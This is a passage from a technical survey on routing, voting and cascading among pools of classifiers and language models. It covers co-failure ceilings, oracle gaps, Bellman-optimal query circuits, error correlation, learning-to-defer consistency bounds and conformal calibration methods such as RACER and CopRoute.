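Every pairwise statistic is the same in both pools, yet the ceiling is 100% for pool A and 75% for pool B. A high ceiling also does not make a pool easy to use. If the labels are binary, a majority vote is right on only 25% of inputs in pool A, because two members are usually wrong together. In pool B it is right on 75% of inputs, which matches the ceiling.

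On the mathematics problems, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted a β of 2.1%, but the true figure was about 2.5 times as high. The discrepancy grew with the size of the pool. Chen attributes it to problems that every model gets wrong. Suppose all members err on the same 5% of inputs, and each errs independently on 20% of the rest. Then β is 8.8% with two members and 5.03% with five, and adding more members cannot bring it below 5%.

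The ceiling is much less informative when there are few possible labels. Ten classifiers that guess at random between "malicious" and "benign" are all wrong on only about 0.1% of files. Their ceiling is therefore 99.9%, but no system could combine them to do better than chance. Chen found a related effect with graduate-level science questions. When the questions were multiple choice, at least one of 52 models answered each of the 130 questions correctly. When Chen removed the options and had 18 models write their own answers, all 18 failed on 10 of 79 questions. Specialised classifiers also choose from a fixed list, so a small β may partly reflect lucky guesses.

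Luck can also affect oracle accuracy, because a language model may solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) ran each model 30 times per problem and found that the oracle accuracy of one three-model pool varied from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which run was counted. This variation matters when the possible gain is only a point or two, but it explains little of the larger gaps. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced single answers with the majority result of ten runs, and oracle accuracy on their nine-model benchmark fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%.

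### How much of the gap routers capture

Chen tested four routers on a smaller pool of 15 models, using a mix of school mathematics, general knowledge and science questions. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 92.3% of the time and the oracle 96.7%, so a perfect router could have gained 4.4 points. A simple router trained on the words in each question captured 9% of that gain, too little to distinguish from zero. A stronger router that predicted each model's chance of success did slightly worse than always using the best model, and one trained to name the best model directly did much worse. The fourth router, the language model GPT-5-mini, received each question with a short description of every model's strengths. It gained nothing because it chose Claude Opus 4.8 every time.

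That last result is the closest to an LLM orchestrator, but it concerns one small model choosing among general-purpose models with similar abilities. The larger 67-model study included no router because Chen had not stored the questions alongside the results.

Other studies found larger possible gains, but their routers also fell well short of them. Lu and colleagues compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best was 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle, and the top five were within about a fifth of a point of each other on average. One of those five simply looked up similar past queries. Training on over ten times as much data, with larger and better-adapted text models, raised accuracy by an average of just 1.24 points. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, studied eight small models and found gaps of 9.7 to 30.7 points, of which the best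 routers recovered between 7.5% and 14.4%. The Switchcraft router did better, capturing about a quarter of its possible gain.

The oracle's choice is based on which answers are correct, but a router has to choose before there are any answers. Suppose that on every input exactly one of two classifiers is right, and nothing about the input indicates which. The oracle is then always right, and the best possible router is right half the time. Shihab and colleagues therefore distinguish three gains: the oracle's, the best possible with the information a router receives, and the one a particular router achieves. A poor result for one router shows only that it did not find a useful signal. It is stronger evidence that the query alone contains little useful signal when so many methods get similar results, though this is not proof.

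Lu and colleagues found that routers mostly learn which models are good overall, which is little help on queries that few models answer correctly. In their nine-model benchmark, three or fewer models were right on 14% of queries, and those queries accounted for 65% of the gap to the oracle. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) likewise reports that routers often miss the right model when only one or a few have the answer.

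*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) ran 14 models on 294 queries, and the oracle beat the best single model by 31 queries. Choosing one model for each of seven types of task recovered 19 of them. That figure is somewhat optimistic because the models were chosen using the same queries. The result is still encouraging for pools of specialists, since recognising the type of task is usually the easy part of orchestrating them. Gaining the remaining 12 queries is more like choosing between two classifiers for the same disease when one happens to be right about a particular patient.

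If an orchestrator cannot tell in advance which member will be right, it can call several, at a higher cost, but taking a plain vote is risky. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from the 15 models, and on a set of hard questions the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member. Results were better when the members were roughly equal in accuracy, with three different models beating three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

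### Deciding whether to make another call

A system can also use each answer to decide whether to query another classifier. In *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026) work out the best way to do this. They call any procedure that queries classifiers and combines their outputs a circuit, a term that covers routing, voting and cascades. The best circuit never needs to query several classifiers at once, because querying them one at a time gives the same information at the same cost and allows it to stop early. Querying them one at a time may take longer, but the paper's measure of cost doesn't include time.

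For a given input, let the state s be the list of members called so far and what each returned. From s, the system estimates the probability q(s) that the true label is 1. If it stops and picks the likelier label, its chance of error is e(s) = min{q(s), 1 − q(s)}. If it calls member i instead, it pays a cost cᵢ and receives an answer x. The lowest achievable total of error and cost from state s is then

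V(s) = min{ e(s), minᵢ [ λcᵢ + Σₓ Pᵢ(x) V(s + (i, x)) ] }.

This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a decision now in terms of the best decisions later. Pᵢ(x) is the probability that member i returns x, s + (i, x) is the state after it does, and λ is the amount of error that counts the same as one unit of cost. Dynamic programming solves the equation backwards, starting with the states in which every member has already answered and the only option is to stop.

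Suppose a pool has one classifier with 90% accuracy and two with 80%, their errors are independent, and each call costs c. After the 90% classifier answers, the chance of error is 10%. One call to an 80% classifier cannot change the label, because its weight of 1.39 is less than the first classifier's 2.20, so a system that looked only one step ahead would stop. But if the second classifier disagrees with the first, which happens 26% of the time, a third call might overturn the label. If the second agrees, the third cannot change the label, so the system stops. Following this plan reduces the error to 7.2% for an average of 1.26 further calls, so it is worthwhile if 1.26λc is less than 0.028.

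The calculation grows quickly with the size of the pool, because each member can be uncalled, have returned 0 or have returned 1. A pool of n members therefore has 3ⁿ states, which is 6,561 for eight members and about 387 million for 18. Khalaf and colleagues selected eight members from each of their two largest pools for this reason.

#### The error floor and the value of a new member

If the number of calls does not matter, the best circuit calls every member and picks the more likely label given all of their outputs. Its error rate is the Bayes error for those outputs, the lowest that any circuit built from the pool can achieve.

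A new member can lower this floor only if it adds information about the true label. A copy of an existing classifier adds none, even if it is 95% accurate. A binary classifier that is right only 10% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time, since the system can reverse its answers. Khalaf and colleagues prove that adding a member lowers the floor by at most

√(½ · I),

where I is the mutual information between the new member's output and the true label, given the input and the outputs already available. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

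The formula gives only an upper limit. In the opening example, it allows a reduction of up to 6 points when a 60% classifier joins the 90% one, but the true reduction is zero because the weaker classifier's answer never changes the label. The formula was still a good guide for building pools. On the four tasks for which Khalaf and colleagues show this test, repeatedly adding the most informative member matched the full pool with two or three members and beat adding the most accurate or the cheapest members first.

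#### Results on seven tasks

To use the equation, a system needs to estimate the probabilities in it. Khalaf and colleagues trained a small neural network on labelled examples to do this. Its inputs are an embedding of the text (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and any answers received so far. They tested the method on seven tasks with two possible labels each.

| Task | What the label decides | Pool |
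|---|---|---|
| AgentJudgeBench | Whether an AI agent's planned tool calls are correct | 7 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| BeaverTails | Whether a chatbot's response is unsafe | 7 open-weight models |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Which of two answers to a reasoning question is right | 46 models |
| Decision Index | Six kinds of decision, such as whether a tweet is sarcastic | 18 models |
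| HealthBench | Whether a medical response meets a physician's criterion | 8 settings of 3 open-weight models |
| LMArena | Which of two responses a person will prefer | 7 open-weight models |
| PolitiCAUSE | Whether a political sentence states a cause | 7 open-weight models |

The circuits were more accurate than each individual model on all seven tasks, and they beat the routing and cascade methods at nearly every budget. Accuracy here gives both labels equal weight. The most useful model was not always the strongest. On BeaverTails, the cheapest model provided the most information for its cost, so the circuit called it on most inputs and used the expensive models only at the highest budgets.

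The circuits' confidence was also more reliable than that of majority voting. On six of the tasks, the average difference between the circuits' confidence and their accuracy was at most 2.1 points, and on BIG-Bench Hard it was at most 5.2. For majority voting, the difference ranged from 4.8 to 24.6 points.

Part of the advantage may come from the neural network acting as an extra classifier, since it is trained on the task and can predict a label from the text without calling any model. A router that has to return some model's answer cannot do this. The comparison does not separate this benefit from the benefit of choosing calls well.

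Extra calls help most on inputs where most answers are right but some are wrong. On those inputs, the circuit improved on the network's own prediction by 5 to 44 points. Where most of the models were wrong, further calls tended to reinforce the error. The method also needs labelled examples for each task, and new ones whenever the pool changes. All the members were language models, so the results do not show how well the method would work with narrow classifiers.

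### Two different limits

The co-failure ceiling is the accuracy possible if we always knew which member was right but could only choose among the labels the members returned. The Bayes error floor is the lowest error possible when any label can be chosen, using only the input and the members' outputs. In the opening example, all three classifiers are wrong on 1.6% of files, so the ceiling is 98.4%, but the best use of their votes is right only 90% of the time. For binary classifiers, the second figure is usually the more realistic target, because when members disagree, at least one must be right, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

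A system can also exceed the ceiling by returning a label that no classifier chose. Suppose every detector in a pool wrongly flags a certain kind of compressed installer as malicious. These files count towards β, and no vote or router can label them correctly. A system that has learned about the shared fault can still label them benign. Khalaf and colleagues' circuits can do this because they predict the likelier true label instead of copying a classifier's answer.

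An LLM orchestrator can exceed Chen's ceiling because it may overrule all of its classifiers, and the ceiling strictly applies only to orchestrators that always pass on some member's answer. If the orchestrator also examines the file, it brings in new evidence and in effect becomes another member of the pool. Both limits then need recalculating with its own judgement included. Neither limit indicates whether the orchestrator will overrule its classifiers at the right times.

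### Does independence hold for deterministic classifiers?

The weighted vote and the circuits assume different kinds of independence. Log-odds weights and the Dawid–Skene method require errors to be independent among inputs with the same true label. Khalaf and colleagues assume only that answers to one particular input are independent, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random and each call uses fresh randomness. They tested this by calling eight models 100 times each on 20 BeaverTails prompts. On any one prompt, correlations between two models' answers were small, from −0.10 to 0.15. Across prompts, the correlations reached 0.69, because the same prompts tended to be difficult for different models.

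Most specialised classifiers are deterministic, so they always return the same output for the same input. For a single input, the independence assumption is then trivially true, since two fixed answers cannot vary together. Calling a classifier again adds nothing, so results that depend on repeated calls no longer apply. For example, Khalaf and colleagues prove that error on a given input can shrink exponentially as spending grows, but only if the system can keep drawing fresh answers. They note that language models set to temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness, are an exception to their view of repeated calls.

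For deterministic classifiers, the important question is whether errors coincide across inputs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine language models from seven developers, all at temperature 0. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The correlation between two models' errors averaged φ = 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that k members are worth:

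k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

If the average correlation stayed the same, an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. Unanimous answers were right only 90.9% of the time.

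Kohli checked whether the shortfall arose simply because the same pairs were difficult for all the models. Grouping the pairs by how much people disagreed about them explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with finer groups. Across four datasets, the Dawid–Skene method and accuracy-based weights closed at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct answers. The test probably overstates the problem somewhat, because a third of the pairs were those people disagreed about most, and some of the shared "errors" on them may be reasonable readings.

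The errors of narrow classifiers that take different inputs, such as a file's code and its recorded behaviour, might be less correlated than those of nine general language models, though classifiers that share training data might have more correlated errors. Developers can measure this by running the whole pool on the same labelled cases and counting how often classifiers get the same case wrong.

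A system can also model the dependence between classifiers' errors instead of assuming they are independent. The neural network in Khalaf and colleagues' system sorts inputs into a few hidden types, estimates how each classifier behaves on each type, and updates its estimate of the input's type after every answer. If one classifier's answer suggests a type of input that the others often get wrong, the system gives their later agreement less weight. On six of the seven tasks, the network's predicted error correlations were within 4% of the measured ones on average. On BIG-Bench Hard, which had the least data, it recovered roughly 83% to 85% of the correlation.

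## What can be guaranteed about the choice of classifier?

Developers can guarantee that the classifiers a router calls will include a correct one on, say, 95% of inputs, as long as new inputs are like the labelled ones used for calibration. This method, conformal calibration, works even with a bad router, but a bad router will call more classifiers. For routers that pick a single classifier, a separate body of theory called learning to defer shows which training methods lead to the best possible choices given unlimited data, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum error rate for any particular router. Neither result applies to a language model that picks tools freely, unless its picks go through the same training or calibration.

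### Training a router to defer

In learning to defer, a system learns from data which expert should handle each input. The experts can be people or models. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies the two-stage version, in which developers train the experts first, then keep them fixed while a router learns to choose among them. This version suits a pool of classifiers that are already trained.

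Let cⱼ(x, y) be the cost of sending input x, whose true label is y, to classifier j. In the simplest case the cost is 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right, plus a fee for the call. If r(x) is the classifier that the router picks, the deferral loss is the cost of that classifier alone:

L(r; x, y) = Σⱼ cⱼ(x, y) · 1[r(x) = j],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The best possible router picks the classifier with the lowest expected cost for each input. Suppose that on a certain kind of X-ray, classifier A is wrong 10% of the time and has a fee of 0.05, while classifier B is wrong 20% of the time and is free. Their expected costs are 0.15 and 0.20, so the best router picks A.

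Training can't minimise this loss directly. The router computes a score for each classifier and picks the highest, so a small change in the scores usually leaves the choice, and therefore the loss, exactly as it was. Gradient descent improves a model through many small changes and needs a slope to follow, but this loss is flat almost everywhere. Developers instead minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, analyse a standard one:

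Φ(s; x, y) = −Σⱼ (C₀ − cⱼ(x, y)) · ln pⱼ(x).

Here C₀ is an upper limit on the cost, and pⱼ is classifier j's score after a softmax, which turns the scores s into probabilities that add up to 1. Classifiers with lower costs have larger weights, so training raises their scores. In the X-ray example, C₀ is 1.05 and the average weights are 0.90 for A and 0.85 for B. The surrogate is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to those weights, at 51.4% for A and 48.6% for B. The router then correctly picks A, but the probabilities are so close that a small estimation error could reverse the choice.

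### What consistency promises

A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if minimising its average value also minimises the deferral loss. This normally assumes that the router can represent any scoring function, but real routers can represent only some, such as linear ones. H-consistency bounds cover this case, where H is the set of functions the router can represent. Montreuil and colleagues (2025) give the general form, which relates how far each loss is from its minimum for every function in H, and corrects for what H cannot achieve input by input.

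For the surrogate above, with no restriction on the scoring function, the 2026 paper by Montreuil and colleagues proves that

excess deferral loss ≤ 2√(C₀ × excess surrogate loss),

where "excess" means the distance above the minimum. If C₀ is 1 and training brings the surrogate to within 0.01 of its minimum, the router's expected cost is at most 0.20 above the best possible. Getting that down to 0.05 would require a surrogate within about 0.0006 of its minimum.

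This guarantee does not bound a deployed router's error. Developers can measure the surrogate loss on test cases, but its minimum depends on the unknown distribution of the data, so they do not know how far the router's loss is above that minimum. The guarantee also compares the router only with the best router for the same pool, and even that best router may perform poorly and cannot beat the co-failure ceiling.

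Consistency does rule out training methods that lead to the wrong choice however much data they get, and such methods can look reasonable. In the problem in the 2026 paper, the router chooses both a classifier and any extra information to give it, such as an earlier scan. An obvious surrogate multiplies a loss for choosing the classifier by a loss for choosing the information. Suppose classifier A has a cost of 0.10 without the earlier scan and 0.90 with it, while B has a cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is A without the scan. With exponential losses, though, training compares the classifiers by 2√(uv), where u and v are a classifier's two costs. This comes to 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B, so the router learns to pick B. A's high cost with the scan counts against it, even though the router could use A without the scan.

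### Larger pools and missing data

A consistent surrogate loss can still train a system badly. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that train their own classifier together with the router. Most earlier methods put all the labels and all the experts into one softmax, where they compete for probability. In the simplest of these methods, every expert that is right about a training case adds a term to the loss. If six of eight experts are right, the case counts seven times as much as it would in ordinary training. Cases that most experts get right tend to be easy, so training concentrates on inputs where the choice of expert hardly matters.

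One earlier fix rewards only the correct expert with the highest score. The softmax then lowers the scores of the other correct experts, so an expert that starts with a slightly lower score falls further behind, and the router may never learn to use a rare specialist. This would be a serious fault in a pool of narrow classifiers, since rare specialists are a large part of the reason for having such a pool.

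The paper's alternative has a softmax for the labels and a separate yes-or-no output for each expert, which estimates the chance that the expert will be right. The constant in its consistency bound is

max{2√2, √(2J/λ)},

where J is the number of experts and λ is the total weight on their outputs. If λ grows in proportion to J, the constant does not grow with the pool. In tests on synthetic data and three real datasets, this was the only method compared that stayed stable as the pool grew and beat a standalone classifier on every real dataset.

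Training also requires knowing how each option would have done on each case, which is expensive if an option involves a paid test or an extra scan. Developers might pay for only one of K sources of information per case, chosen at random, and give the observed results K times the weight to compensate. The paper on expert-conditional advice shows that this multiplies the variance due to an option's own errors by K. Montreuil and colleagues reduce the problem by using one free classifier as a reference, since its result is known for every case. If the reference is wrong on 20% of cases, and an option is wrong on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, the option's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. Cases without the paid information still improve the estimate of how often the reference is wrong.

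### Pools that change

Everything above assumes a fixed pool of experts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows the pool to change. In each round, the system receives an input and a list of the available experts, then either labels the input itself or defers to one of the experts. Afterwards it learns only whether the option it chose was right. It usually chooses the option with the highest score, but sometimes picks at random to learn about the others.

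The guarantee is about regret, the system's total extra cost compared with the best fixed scoring rule in hindsight. Over T rounds, expected regret is at most of the order of

(B·N^(3/2)·ρ + 1) · T^(2/3),

where N is the number of labels plus the number of experts, and B and ρ limit the size of the router's weights and inputs. Under a further condition on the scores, the growth with T slows to √T. In both cases the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, but this may take a long time. With two labels and eight experts, N^(3/2) is about 32. Even if Bρ is 1 and the bound has no hidden constant, it allows an average regret above 1, the highest possible cost, until about 35,000 inputs have gone by. The proof also needs linear scores and some technical assumptions about the surrogate. In medicine the feedback itself may be the bigger obstacle, since a confirmed diagnosis can take months.

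### Certifying a set of classifiers

Conformal calibration gives a guarantee that does not depend on training going well. It lets the router call several classifiers and limits the all-miss risk, the probability that every classifier it calls is wrong. Hao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RACER*, state the problem as follows. For an input X, let C(X) be the set of classifiers that the router calls and G(X) the set that would be right. The aim is to

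minimise E|C(X)| subject to P(C(X) ∩ G(X) = ∅) ≤ α.

In words, the router should make as few calls as possible on average, while the all-miss risk stays at or below a target α, such as 5%. The usual solution has four steps:

1. Developers fix a rule that gives each classifier a score on each input, with lower scores for classifiers to call sooner. For a threshold λ, the router calls every classifier whose score is at most λ.
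2. They run the whole pool on n labelled cases that they have not used for anything else.
3. For each possible λ, they count the misses c, the cases on which every called classifier is wrong. The observed all-miss rate is R = c/n.
4. They choose the smallest λ for which (n/(n+1))·R + 1/(n+1) ≤ α.

The last condition is the same as (c + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With 999 calibration cases and α = 0.05, it allows at most 49 misses, because 50/1000 is exactly 5%. With 19 cases it allows none. With fewer than 19 no threshold can pass, since even 18 cases with no misses give 1/19, which is more than 5%.

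A ranking argument shows why the rule works. As the threshold rises, a case starts as a miss and becomes a hit when the router first calls a classifier that is right about it. Suppose the 999 calibration cases and one new case are ranked, from lowest to highest, by the threshold at which they become hits. The proof assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution, so the new case is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 places. The rule sets λ at the 950th of the 999 calibration values, so the new case can be a miss only if it is among the top 50, which has a probability of at most 5%.

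The argument does not need independent errors or calibrated confidences, unlike the weighted votes that combine classifiers' answers. The added 1 in the formula effectively counts the new case as a miss. *CopRoute* (Kasa, Kasa and Gupta, 2026) proves that no deterministic rule of this kind can use a smaller correction and still be valid for all exchangeable data.

The sets must be nested, so that raising the threshold can add classifiers but never remove one. Otherwise a case could turn from a hit back into a miss, and there would be no single value by which to rank it. Developers must also freeze the scoring rule before they look at the calibration labels. If they calibrate 20 routers and keep the one that makes the fewest calls, they favour a router that happened to do well on those cases. The new case had no part in that choice, so it is no longer interchangeable with the calibration cases.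 Developers can instead compare routers on separate validation cases and then calibrate only the best one.

### What the 5% is an average of

The guarantee averages over all inputs. Suppose 1% of files are malicious, and every classifier the router calls on them is wrong. The all-miss risk is then at least 1%, but the router can still meet a 5% target while being useless for its purpose. One remedy is to calibrate a second threshold on malicious files alone and use the larger of the two. For a 5% target, this requires at least 19 malicious files. Because the sets are nested, the larger threshold satisfies both guarantees.

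The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration cases that developers happen to draw. If cases are independent and scores never tie, the true risk of routers calibrated on 999 cases varies around 5% with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so nearly half of those routers would be slightly above the target. With only 19 cases, about one router in seven would have a true risk above 10%. Anyone who needs assurance about a particular router should therefore use many calibration cases or a stricter target.

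A low all-miss risk, like a high co-failure ceiling, means little when there are only two labels. If a system calls one detector that always answers "malicious" and another that always answers "benign", the risk is zero because one of them is always right, but their answers provide no information. The certificate is more informative when there are many labels or few calls. In every case, it applies to the set of classifiers, not to the label that the system finally issues.

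### RACER

RACER can be added to any router that scores each member of the pool. Its RACER-P version ranks members by their estimated chance of success, and its RACER-G version ranks them by how far they score below the top member. After calibration, the system calls every member within the threshold and combines their answers by a plain or weighted vote.

RACER can also abstain. Hao and colleagues add a "null" member to the pool, which counts as correct whenever every real member is wrong. The null member is more likely to enter the set when no real member has a high score, and the system abstains if the set contains only the null member. If the cases are independent and there are no ties, the risk is between α − 2/(n + 1) and α. For 999 cases and a 5% target, that is between 4.8% and 5%, so the method is not much stricter than the target requires.

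However, this risk differs from the all-miss risk. If the set contains the null member and some real ones, the system ignores the null member and answers anyway. When all the real members are wrong, this still counts as a success. In a pool where all members fail together on 13% of inputs, RACER could meet a 5% target and still answer most of those inputs, using only wrong answers.

Hao and colleagues tested RACER on seven open-weight language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using four benchmarks and three routers. They report that the risk stayed within its 10% target. The best version answered 62.1% of questions correctly on average, compared with 60.9% for the same router without RACER and 57.1% for the best single model. However, picking the best of the seven models for each benchmark also gives an average of 62.1%, and on three of the four benchmarks a single model beat every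 version of RACER. RACER's main contribution is therefore the calibration method.

### CopRoute

RACER scores each member separately, so it may call two members that fail on the same inputs. CopRoute, from October 2026, chooses an order in which each member makes up for the failures of the earlier ones.

Suppose developers set aside 100 labelled files to design the order of detectors. Detector A is right on 80 of them, B on 78 and C on 60. Of the 20 files that A gets wrong, B is right on 2 and C on a different 15. Ranking by accuracy would put B second, and A and B together would miss 18 files. CopRoute puts C second because C is right on more of the files that A gets wrong, and A and C together miss only 5. This method is greedy because it always takes the largest immediate gain.

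The order determines how many calls the system makes before it reaches a correct detector. The average is 1.25 calls with the order A, C, B and 1.38 with A, B, C, counting three calls for each of the 3 files that all the detectors get wrong. Kasa and colleagues show that the greedy order's average is at most four times the lowest average of any fixed order. They also show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor for every dataset unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

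The factor of four is tight in the worst case but often too loose to be informative about a real pool. In the example, it would allow an average of 5 calls, more than the three detectors in the pool. It also applies only to the files used to design the order. A version for new inputs adds a margin for sampling error, which is below 1.5 calls for the paper's 11-model pools but tens of calls for 100 models. The evidence that CopRoute saves calls on new inputs therefore comes from experiments.

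Greedy ordering can also miss the best combination. Kasa and colleagues give an example with three members that are wrong 40%, 50% and 50% of the time. The two weaker members are never wrong on the same input, so one of them is always right. But greedy ordering starts with the strongest member, and in any pair that includes it, both members are wrong on 20% of inputs.

#### How many to call

The order is the same for every input, but the number of calls varies. For each input, a router estimates the probability pⱼ(x) that the member in position j is right. The member in position k then gets the score

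sₖ(x) = 1 − (1 − p₁(x)) × … × (1 − pₖ₋₁(x)),

which estimates the chance that at least one of the members before it is right. The first member's score is 0, so CopRoute always calls it. Suppose the calibrated threshold is 0.85, and on some file A has an 80% chance of being right and C has 60%. C's score is then 0.80 and B's is 0.92, so the system calls A and C. On a file where A's chance is 95%, C's score is 0.95 and the system calls only A.

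Multiplying the probabilities assumes that errors are independent, which is often wrong. The guarantee still holds because calibration adjusts the threshold based on the actual number of misses. Kasa and colleagues tried correcting the formula for shared errors, but this changed nothing in 12 of 20 comparisons and increased the number of calls in some of the others. The savings come from the order of the members, and ranking them by accuracy instead led to as many as 27 extra calls per query.

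#### When no certificate is possible

If calling the whole pool still produces too many misses, CopRoute returns NON-CERTIFIED and does not deploy a router. Unlike RACER, it has no null member and counts a decision to call nothing as a miss. Whether a target is achievable depends on the pool's co-failure rate β, the share of queries on which every model fails, which no ordering or scoring rule can change. On one set of programming problems, all 11 models failed on 13.4% of queries, so neither a 5% nor a 10% target was achievable. On a set of intermediate algebra problems, all 100 models in a larger pool failed on 40.4%.

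When β is close to the target, whether a router can be certified depends on which cases end up in the calibration set. Kasa and colleagues repeated each experiment with 20 random splits of the data, and on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, only 8 splits allowed a certificate at 5%. The theorem limits the chance that a router is certified and then misses the target, which is a weaker guarantee than limiting the share of certified routers that miss it. If certificates are possible only 40% of the time, the theorem alone would allow up to 0.05/0.4 = 12.5% of certified routers to miss the target. A developer who keeps drawing new calibration sets until one passes therefore does not get the 5% guarantee.

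#### Results

The experiments covered ten datasets, four with a pool of 11 language models and six with pools of 100 to 500. In the main comparison, CopRoute needed the fewest calls on nine of the ten datasets at a 5% target and on eight at 10%. The exception at 5% was a set of algebra problems on which only 3 of the 20 splits allowed a certificate. CopRoute made a median of 24% fewer calls than RACER-G at the same certified all-miss risk, and up to 79% fewer. On MuSR at 10%, with a pool of 100, it needed 12.7 calls per query, compared with 44.6 for RACER-G.

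A stricter target can require many more model calls. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, CopRoute called an average of 3.0 of the 11 models at a 10% target and 7.8 at 5%. The number of calls also depended on the data used to design the order. Using an order designed on a different dataset added at most 2.1 calls in the 11-model pools, but 24 to 43 calls on MuSR.

All the members were language models answering benchmark questions. The proof would also hold for narrow classifiers, but the savings might not, because a fixed order would waste calls on unsuitable classifiers if only one suits each type of input. A simple remedy would be to sort inputs by type first and calibrate a separate order for each type.

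### A gate that is calibrated only on average

Many routers use thresholds that developers tuned on past data, without a guaranteed bound on errors. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) describes a recent example, StepGate. A small language model on the user's device proposes each tool call, and a gate estimates the probability that the call is wrong. If the estimate is low, the device makes the call. If it is high, a larger model takes over that step. If it is in between, the small model may get one more try.

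In a test on 100 multi-step tasks, Qwen2.5-1.5B alone completed 48% and Qwen2.5-7B alone completed 82%. StepGate completed 69% while sending 30% of the steps to the larger model. When a random 30% of steps were sent instead, the completion rate was 60%, and the 9-point difference was not statistically clear. Both Qwen models are small by current standards, so the results may not carry over to stronger orchestrators.

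Younesi calibrated the gate so that its predicted failure rates would match the actual rates on average, which is a weaker aim than bounding the risk. The gate did not fully achieve this. On 52 single-step test tasks, one version's predictions differed from the actual failure rates by an average of 21 points. A threshold on such estimates may still help identify steps worth escalating, but a threshold of 10% does not guarantee that the remaining steps fail at most 10% of the time.

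RACER's method would not transfer easily, because the steps of an agent's run are not exchangeable. Each step depends on earlier choices and on what the tools returned. Younesi suggests calibrating on whole runs instead. For an orchestrator of classifiers, one run would be one patient or one file, and a miss would be a run in which every called classifier was wrong. Calibrating on whole runs would restore exchangeability, but the sets of called classifiers might no longer be nested. With a looser threshold, the orchestrator might make an extra call early and, because of the result, not call the classifier that would have been right.

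### What breaks the guarantee

A conformal guarantee fails if new inputs differ from the calibration cases. Kasa and colleagues measured this by calibrating on one dataset and using the same threshold on another. In the pools of 100 models, the true all-miss risk exceeded the target by an average of 12 to 22 points, depending on the routing method, and CopRoute was the worst affected. In the 11-model pools the excess was at most 1.6 points, so the damage depends on how different the datasets are. Recalibrating on the new data restored the guarantee every time. A hospital that installs a router from elsewhere should therefore calibrate it on its own patients, and recalibrate when its scanners or patients change. The guarantee also fails, for the same reason, if attackers choose inputs to mislead the router.

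Replacing a classifier also invalidates the certificate, even if the new version is more accurate overall. The calibration counts describe the old version, and the new one may fail on cases where the router relied on the old one. Developers can run the new version on the stored cases and recalibrate, which takes little work if those cases were not used to train or select it. An outside company that hosts a classifier may update it without notice, so developers need a fixed version or regular checks. Adding a classifier to the pool does not affect the certificate as long as the router keeps calling the same ones as before.

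A router's guarantee does not automatically apply when a language model chooses tools in free text. For example, if a calibrated router returns three classifiers, the orchestrator might call only one of them, chosen by its description. The guarantee covers the set of three, and the one called may be wrong much more often. The software can prevent this by calling all three itself. The orchestrator can then call other classifiers without weakening the guarantee, because an extra call never increases the all-miss risk.

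Alternatively, developers can calibrate the language model's own choices. They would have it score every classifier, then freeze the model version, prompt and settings and calibrate a threshold on the scores. Any later change to the prompt would require a new calibration. A decision model like the one in the System 1 agents, which assigns a probability to each tool on a fixed list, already produces suitable scores. The theorem would apply even if the scores were poor, but poor scores would lead to more classifier calls. None of these studies tested an LLM orchestrator in this way.

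## What can be guaranteed about the final label?

Developers can put a provable limit on how often the final label is wrong, but the system usually has to decline some inputs to stay within it. A certificate for the called classifiers is not enough. Suppose the called set contains a correct classifier on all but a share α of inputs. The final label can still be wrong in two ways. Either every called classifier is wrong, or at least one is right and the orchestrator issues a wrong label anyway. Therefore

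P(wrong label) ≤ α + P(a right answer is available, but the orchestrator issues a wrong one).

If α is 5% and the orchestrator passes over a right answer on 12% of inputs, the label is wrong on at most 17% of inputs. Calibrating the router guarantees only the 5%. The true error rate can be lower, because an orchestrator that overrules its classifiers is sometimes right when they are all wrong.

The second term can be much larger than the first. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, Kasa and colleagues certified CopRoute at a 5% all-miss risk and then returned the answer of whichever called model had the highest router score. That answer was right 80.4% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best single model. Of the 19.6% of questions the system got wrong, no called model was right on about 5 percentage points' worth, and on the remaining 15 or so a called model was right but the system returned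 a different answer. Loosening the target to 10% raised accuracy slightly, to 81.0%, perhaps because there were fewer wrong answers to choose from.

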